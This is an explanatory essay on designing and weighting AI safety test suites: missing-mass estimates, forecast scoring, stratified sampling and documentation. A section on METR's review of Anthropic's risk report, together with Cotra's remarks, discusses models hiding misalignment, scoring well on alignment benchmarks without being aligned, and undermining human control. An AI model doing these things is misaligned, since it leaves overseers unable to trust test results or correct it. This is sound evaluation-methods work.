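The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of event that a sample has not yet contained. The usual estimate, called Good-Turing, is *f*₁/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good later published it.

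Suppose testers have collected 500 failures and sorted them into kinds, and 20 of the kinds appeared only once. The estimate is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{20}{500} = 4\%$$

so there is about a 4% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind.

To see why this works, imagine that the testers collect one more failure, shuffle all 501, and treat a random one as the last to arrive. It would have been new exactly when no other failure in the pile is of its kind. In symbols, if kind *y* makes up a share *p* of failures, it is still unseen after *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Forking* (2026) gives the resulting identity:

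$$\frac{E[f_1 \text{ among } n+1]}{n+1} = \sum_y p_y(1-p_y)^n$$

The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after *n* failures. Testers have only *n* failures to count, not *n* + 1, so the estimate is very slightly too high on average.

The number of kinds seen exactly twice, *f*₂, helps to show how precise the estimate is and how fast the missing mass will shrink. If *f*₂ is 10, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 1.5% and 6.5%. A common formula from ecology, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), gives an estimate of at least 20 unseen kinds. If these share the 4% equally, each makes up 0.2% of failures and has a 37% chance of not appearing in another 500. The missing mass would then fall to about 1.5%.

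The 4% applies only to the distribution that produced the 500 failures. If they came from English-speaking experts trying to break the model, it is the chance that the next failure those experts find will be new. It can't be used to predict which failures a distressed teenager writing in Tagalog might trigger. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and the one catastrophic failure could easily be in the missing 4%.

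Testers can also distort the count without meaning to. If everyone who discovers a new trick submits three variations of it, no kind appears only once and the estimate drops to zero. The estimate depends just as much on how testers sort failures. It is 100% if they treat every failure as its own kind, and 0% if they put all the odd ones under "other".

Software testers already use the estimate in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* treats each distinct behaviour of the program, such as the path an input takes through the code, as a species to be discovered. If a million inputs have produced 50 paths seen only once, the next input has about a 1-in-20,000 chance of taking a new path. A first crash would also be a new behaviour, so it can't be more likely than that. If none of the million inputs caused a crash, the rule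 of three puts a tighter limit on the chance of one, about 1 in 330,000, but it doesn't measure how much of the program's behaviour remains unexplored. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how to project the discovery rate forward, which helps a tester decide whether to continue.

A red team could do the same if its members worked independently and recorded every success, including repeats. Results from language data suggest some caution. *Forking* uses a version of the estimate to predict how often a familiar piece of text will continue in a way absent from the training data. The estimate followed changes in novelty closely but was too low, an error that would understate the risk in a safety test.

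### Scoring forecasts after release

A developer can also forecast failure rates before release and compare them with the rates observed afterward, as OpenAI did with deployment simulation. The forecaster's dilemma from the weather studies also applies to forecasts of catastrophes. If people check forecasts only after a disaster, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy", in the words of *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015).

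Imagine 1,000 model releases, of which ten lead to a severe incident. An informed forecaster identifies 100 riskier releases and gives each an 8% chance of a severe incident. Eight of them lead to one. The forecaster gives each of the other 900 a 0.22% chance, and two of them lead to one. The table compares this forecaster with two who ignore the models, using the Brier score, for which lower is better.

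| Forecaster | Score on the ten incidents | Score on all 1,000 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.876 | 0.0094 |
| Always forecasts 90% | 0.010 | 0.8020 |
| Always forecasts 0% | 1.000 | 0.0100 |

If forecasters are judged only on the incidents, the alarmist looks highly skilled, and the informed forecaster appears to have played down the danger even though their forecasts were exactly right on average. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also describes this bias.

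Scoring forecasts for every release identifies forecasters who overpredict incidents, but barely separates an informed forecaster from one who never expects an incident. A logarithmic score, like the one OpenAI's researchers registered, separates these two better because it gives an unlimited penalty to a forecast of 0% when an incident occurs.

No score can show that a test suite covers the tail when too few severe incidents have occurred to test the score against. A company that releases ten models a year, each with a 1% chance of a severe incident, would expect one such incident in a decade. It can check its forecasts of common failures within weeks, but their accuracy is weak evidence that its forecasts of the rarest failures are accurate too.

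### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies have to decide whether to use a model long before such evidence arrives. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, was low for its models as of July. It rates severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed as "very unlikely", based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the way the company trained its current models, and its alignment tests. Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is closer to the problem of the tail, and the report lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

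In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If those methods would have produced much the same report about a more dangerous model, the report is little evidence that these models are safe.

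The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November, METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which reached a similarly divided verdict on a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

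The difficulty is not limited to one company. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks are hard to interpret, because training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

Limited capability is a good reason to think a model won't cause a catastrophe, even if its tests cover the tail poorly. But that reason stops applying as models become more capable, and Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly with scale. For a model capable of catastrophic harm, a claim of low risk would have to rest on the safeguards and on the tests that METR doubted.

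## How should a safety test distribution be put together?

A safety test suite should have three separate parts, because no single sample can do the work of all three well. The first is a representative sample of use, which the developer needs to estimate how often the model will fail on average. The second is a set of extra tests for rare conditions already known to be dangerous. For example, learning how a model treats users in crisis takes hundreds of crisis conversations, far more than a representative sample would contain. The third is a set of constructed scenarios for conditions that no record contains, such as when a model has just been given the ability to make payments.

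Building designers divide the work similarly, using a typical weather year to estimate average energy use and extreme years to check for danger. Williams and colleagues describe two goals for testing AI models before release: to stress-test a model in situations that real traffic almost never contains, and to find out how it misbehaves and how often. Software engineers have argued since the 1980s about which goal deserves the effort.

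### Sampling typical use or hunting for faults

Musa and Ackerman (1989) argued in *Quantifying Software Validation* that tests should be drawn from the operational profile, which is what software engineers call the deployment distribution. In Musa's (1999) sample profile for a telephone service, fax calls have a probability of 0.15, so 15% of the tests would be fax calls. Testers record how long the software runs between failures and stop when the failure rate estimated by a statistical model is low enough.

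In Musa and Ackerman's example, testers found 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, and fixing them cut the failure rate from about 13 an hour to less than one. The model then gave 95% confidence that the software would reach its release target within about ten more hours. Engineers without usage logs can build a usage model, which the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes as one or more Markov chains. The usage model produces artificial sequences of use, much as Richardson's generator produces weather.

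Most testers instead hunt for faults, either by choosing inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as values at the edge of the permitted range, or by making sure their tests run every line of the program. A development method called Cleanroom largely replaced such tests with samples of typical use, and the testing expert Boris Beizer attacked it for creating false confidence. Case studies did not settle the argument.

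Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, who included Littlewood and Strigini, compared the two approaches mathematically. They asked what failure rate remains after testers have fixed everything they found. Suppose the software has one fault, which causes a failure with probability *q* in typical use and *d* in a fault-hunting test. After *T* tests, the expected remaining failure rate is

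$$q(1-q)^T \ \text{ for typical use}, \qquad q(1-d)^T \ \text{ for fault hunting}$$

Fault hunting is better than ordinary testing whenever its prompts trigger a failure more often than ordinary conversations do. If a failure occurs once in 10 million ordinary conversations but once in 1,000 red-team attempts, a 95% chance of finding it requires 3,000 red-team attempts, compared with 30 million ordinary tests.

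With several faults, the answer is less obvious. Frankl and colleagues imagined a program that fails in 1.5% of uses. One large fault causes failures in 1% of uses, and five small ones cause failures in 0.1% each. The testers want to bring the failure rate down to 1%, so they must find either the large fault or all five small ones. Each tester gets six tests. The fault hunters aim one at each fault, but have only a 1% chance of hitting the large one.

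| Tester | Finds at least one fault | Reaches the target |
|---|---|---|
| Samples typical use | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Hunts, and always hits the small faults | 100% | 100% |
| Hunts, and hits each small fault 70% of the time | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Hunts, and hits each small fault 50% of the time | 96.9% | 4.1% |

The last tester, who hunts for faults, nearly always finds one, but reaches the target less often than the tester who samples typical use and usually finds nothing. This is because sampling typical use gives six chances to hit the large fault instead of one. The fault hunter still leaves a slightly lower failure rate on average, 1.24% against 1.44%, so which tester is better depends on whether the developer cares about the average or about meeting the target.

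Sampling typical use estimates how often the software will fail in deployment and tends to find the most frequent failures first, but it has almost no chance of finding very rare ones. Fault hunting can find those if the testers guess correctly where to look, but Frankl and colleagues conclude that it cannot demonstrate how reliable the software has become. They see an opportunity to combine the methods at different stages of testing.

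Two of their assumptions matter for AI safety. They assume that every fix works and causes no new failures, which is optimistic for a language model, because retraining can change its behaviour on unrelated prompts. They also measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes a failure, so fixing a fault that kills someone once in a million uses counts no more than fixing an equally rare spelling mistake. They note that their results could be applied separately to each level of severity, which brings the comparison closer to what a safety tester needs.

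### Dividing 10,000 tests

Stratified sampling combines the two approaches. The developer divides the deployment distribution into groups, called strata, and decides how many tests to draw from each. Williams and colleagues suggest using it in deployment simulation to estimate rarer failures.

Let stratum *h* have a share *W* of real use and a failure rate *p*, and let the developer run *n* tests in it. Adding up the measured failure rates, each multiplied by its stratum's share, gives the overall rate. The variance of that estimate is

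$$\text{Var} = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}$$

One more test in a stratum reduces the variance by about $W_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)/n_h^2$. If this reduction is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a test there improves the estimate. The best allocation therefore makes it equal everywhere, which requires

$$n_h \propto W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. To estimate expected harm instead of the failure rate, the developer also multiplies the right-hand side by *c* if a failure in stratum *h* counts as *c* times as severe as an ordinary one.

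For example, suppose ordinary conversations make up 99.9% of use and fail once in 100,000 times. A rare condition makes up 0.1% and fails 2% of the time. The two products are

- for ordinary use, 0.999 × √(0.00001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.00316
- for the rare condition, 0.001 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.00014

The rare condition should get 0.00014/0.00330, or 4.2%, of the tests. If its failures count as 100 times as severe, its product rises to 0.014 and its share to 82%. The table compares these allocations of 10,000 tests with one proportional to use. The true overall failure rate is 3.0 per 100,000.

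| Allocation | Tests of the rare condition | Chance of seeing no failure in it | Standard error of the overall rate, per 100,000 | Standard error of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 10 | 82% | 5.4 | 220% |
| Best for the failure rate | 424 | 0.02% | 3.3 | 34% |
| Best for expected harm | 8,159 | Practically zero | 7.4 | 8.5% |

Of the three allocations, the one that measures harm best gives the worst estimate of the overall failure rate. Even with the best allocation for estimating that rate, the standard error is larger than the rate itself, because 9,576 ordinary tests have only about a 9% chance of containing a failure. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the rate would take about 1.2 million tests with the best allocation, or 3.3 million if tests are allocated in proportion to use. A developer can replay that many conversations but cannot build that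 many scenarios by hand. It therefore makes sense to estimate the ordinary failure rate from a large replay and use hand-built scenarios to test the rare condition.

### Getting back to the real rate

With 8,159 tests of the rare condition, the suite will produce about 163 failures in total. That is 1.6% of all tests, over 500 times the real failure rate. To correct for the oversampling, the developer calculates the failure rate in each stratum and multiplies it by that stratum's share of real use:

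$$0.001 \times \frac{163}{8{,}159} + 0.999 \times \frac{0}{1{,}841} \approx 2.0 \text{ per } 100{,}000$$

This is importance sampling with one weight for each stratum. Here the estimate is a third too low, because 1,841 ordinary tests will probably produce no failures. A single ordinary failure would raise it to about 56 per 100,000. The developer should therefore publish the number of tests and failures in each stratum as well as the combined rate, so readers can see how much of the rate depends on a single failure.

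### When the guesses are wrong

The formula requires the failure rates that the tests are supposed to measure. A developer who wrongly thinks that only 0.1% of tests in the rare condition fail will give that condition about 100 tests instead of 424, and has a 13% chance of seeing no failures. A developer who assumes that none fail will give it no tests and never discover the mistake. Each condition therefore needs a minimum number of tests, however safe it seems.

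A pilot test helps the developer decide how many tests to give the rare condition in the main round. In 200 pilot tests of that condition, the developer can expect about four failures, which would give a 95% interval for the failure rate of roughly 0.5% to 5%. That interval corresponds to between 230 and 650 tests in the main round. Choosing either end of that range would raise the standard error of the overall rate by less than 1%, so a rough estimate is enough. If the pilot finds no failures, the developer can add half a failure to the count and one to the number of tests, as Williams and colleagues do when they compare rates. The estimated failure rate is then 0.25% instead of zero, so the condition stays in the suite.

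A pilot of 200 ordinary conversations is too small to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. The previous model's measured rate is a better starting guess for ordinary use.

Errors in the shares are more serious. If the rare condition makes up 0.2% of use instead of 0.1%, the true overall rate is 5 per 100,000, and running more tests will not correct an estimate of 3 per 100,000. The developer has to measure the shares from traffic, which is difficult for conditions as rare and hard to recognise as psychosis.

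The share of use that each condition accounts for can also change after release. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* proposes a way to update a reliability estimate when usage changes, without testing all the software again. A developer with stratified results can make the same kind of update. If the rare condition grows to 0.3% of use, the developer can calculate, without running another test, that the overall failure rate rises to 7 per 100,000. This assumes that the model still fails in 2% of such conversations, which may be false if its instructions have changed or the new users describe their problems differently.

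The hardest conditions to cover are those that nobody has made into a stratum. If they already occur in ordinary use, a random sample of ordinary conversations will include them in proportion to how often they occur, which is a good reason never to replace that sample entirely with targeted tests. Testing for dangers that come from a model's new abilities still requires constructed scenarios. Developers should report those results separately, because nobody knows what share of real use the scenarios represent.

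### How much worse is one failure than another?

The severity weight can change a suite more than any measurement does. In the example, the rare condition gets 424 tests with a weight of 1, 3,071 with a weight of 10, and 9,779 with a weight of 1,000. Experiments can't determine which weight is right, because the choice depends on how people value different harms.

Software engineers have set such values for decades, sometimes without drawing attention to them. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a table by Musa that ties the permitted failure rate to the cost of a failure. A $1,000 failure may happen once in 1,000 hours, and a failure that kills one or two people, costing around $1 million, may happen once in a million hours. In both cases the expected cost is $1 an hour. A developer who uses the table therefore values a life at roughly $500,000 to $1 million.

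Yu and colleagues recommend basing severity levels on earlier research, professional ethics or regulation. They cite the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade physical injuries, as a model. They also built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. For this benchmark, experts converted the four urgency levels of a clinical scale to weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

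Yu and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time in scenarios involving suicide attempts. Yet they estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, because they assumed that ChatGPT had a 59% share of use and Claude 3%. A health agency could use the burden estimate to decide where to act first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two models. The figures are rough, because a language model graded the replies and agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 sampled items.

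Publishing the weights lets readers who disagree with them substitute their own, but only if the developer also publishes the results for each condition. Readers cannot recover those results from a single weighted score.

### What current rules ask for

The main European guidance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter covers the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The code was still in use in late October 2026, when the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave advice on applying one of its commitments. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports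 that the EU's AI Office sent companies its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI.

The code covers all three parts of a suite to some extent. Companies that sign it agree to:

- test models under conditions that match their expected use, including the tools they will have
- match the skill of the people who might misuse them
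- write scenarios for each major risk, and include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour
- estimate both the probability and the severity of harm
- monitor the model after release

They must also ensure that results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. The code suggests showing this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

These requirements give companies a lot of discretion. A company may express a risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". It must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, but if the model fails 2% of the time, five samples have only about a 10% chance of including a failure. The code mentions sample size and statistical power as possible evidence of a sound evaluation, but its reporting rules do not specifically require companies to report sampling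 weights or the smallest failure rate their tests could detect. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality, deals more directly with unknown conditions. It covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working camera system classifies a white lorry as sky. The 2022 edition sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

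Yu and colleagues go into the most detail about documentation. They ask benchmark builders to list blind spots, weight results by how common each danger is, and record the exact model version, access date, random seeds and grader instructions. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 94% acknowledge uncertainty, but typically only in a disclaimer. They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower limit on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. Treating it as a lower limit would be wrong for a suite of deliberately difficult prompts, because models usually fail those far more often than prompts from real users.

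### What the documentation should state

Williams and colleagues come close to a good standard of documentation. They list the kinds of traffic they left out, give the period their conversations came from, and state the lowest rate at which they expected to detect a new misbehaviour. A suite's documentation should give at least the following information, shown here for the harm-weighted suite of 10,000 tests. The sources, exclusions and dates are invented.

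| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Who collected or wrote them, and whether anyone chose them because earlier models had failed | Replayed conversations, sorted by an automated classifier and not selected for past failures |
| Sampling weights | Each condition's share of the tests and of real use, how the developer estimated the latter, and any severity weights | Rare condition: 82% of tests, 0.1% of use (estimated from traffic), severity weight 100 |
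| Excluded conditions | Users, languages, tools and situations that the suite leaves out | No file attachments, business accounts or conversations in languages other than English |
| Smallest detectable rate | For each condition, the failure rate that would produce at least one detected failure 95% of the time | 1 in 2,700 in the rare condition and 1 in 610 in ordinary use, if the grader misses nothing |
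| Date | When the developer collected the cases, last measured the shares and ran the tests | Cases from June 2026, shares from September, tests run in October |

A developer can publish all of this and still keep the test cases private.
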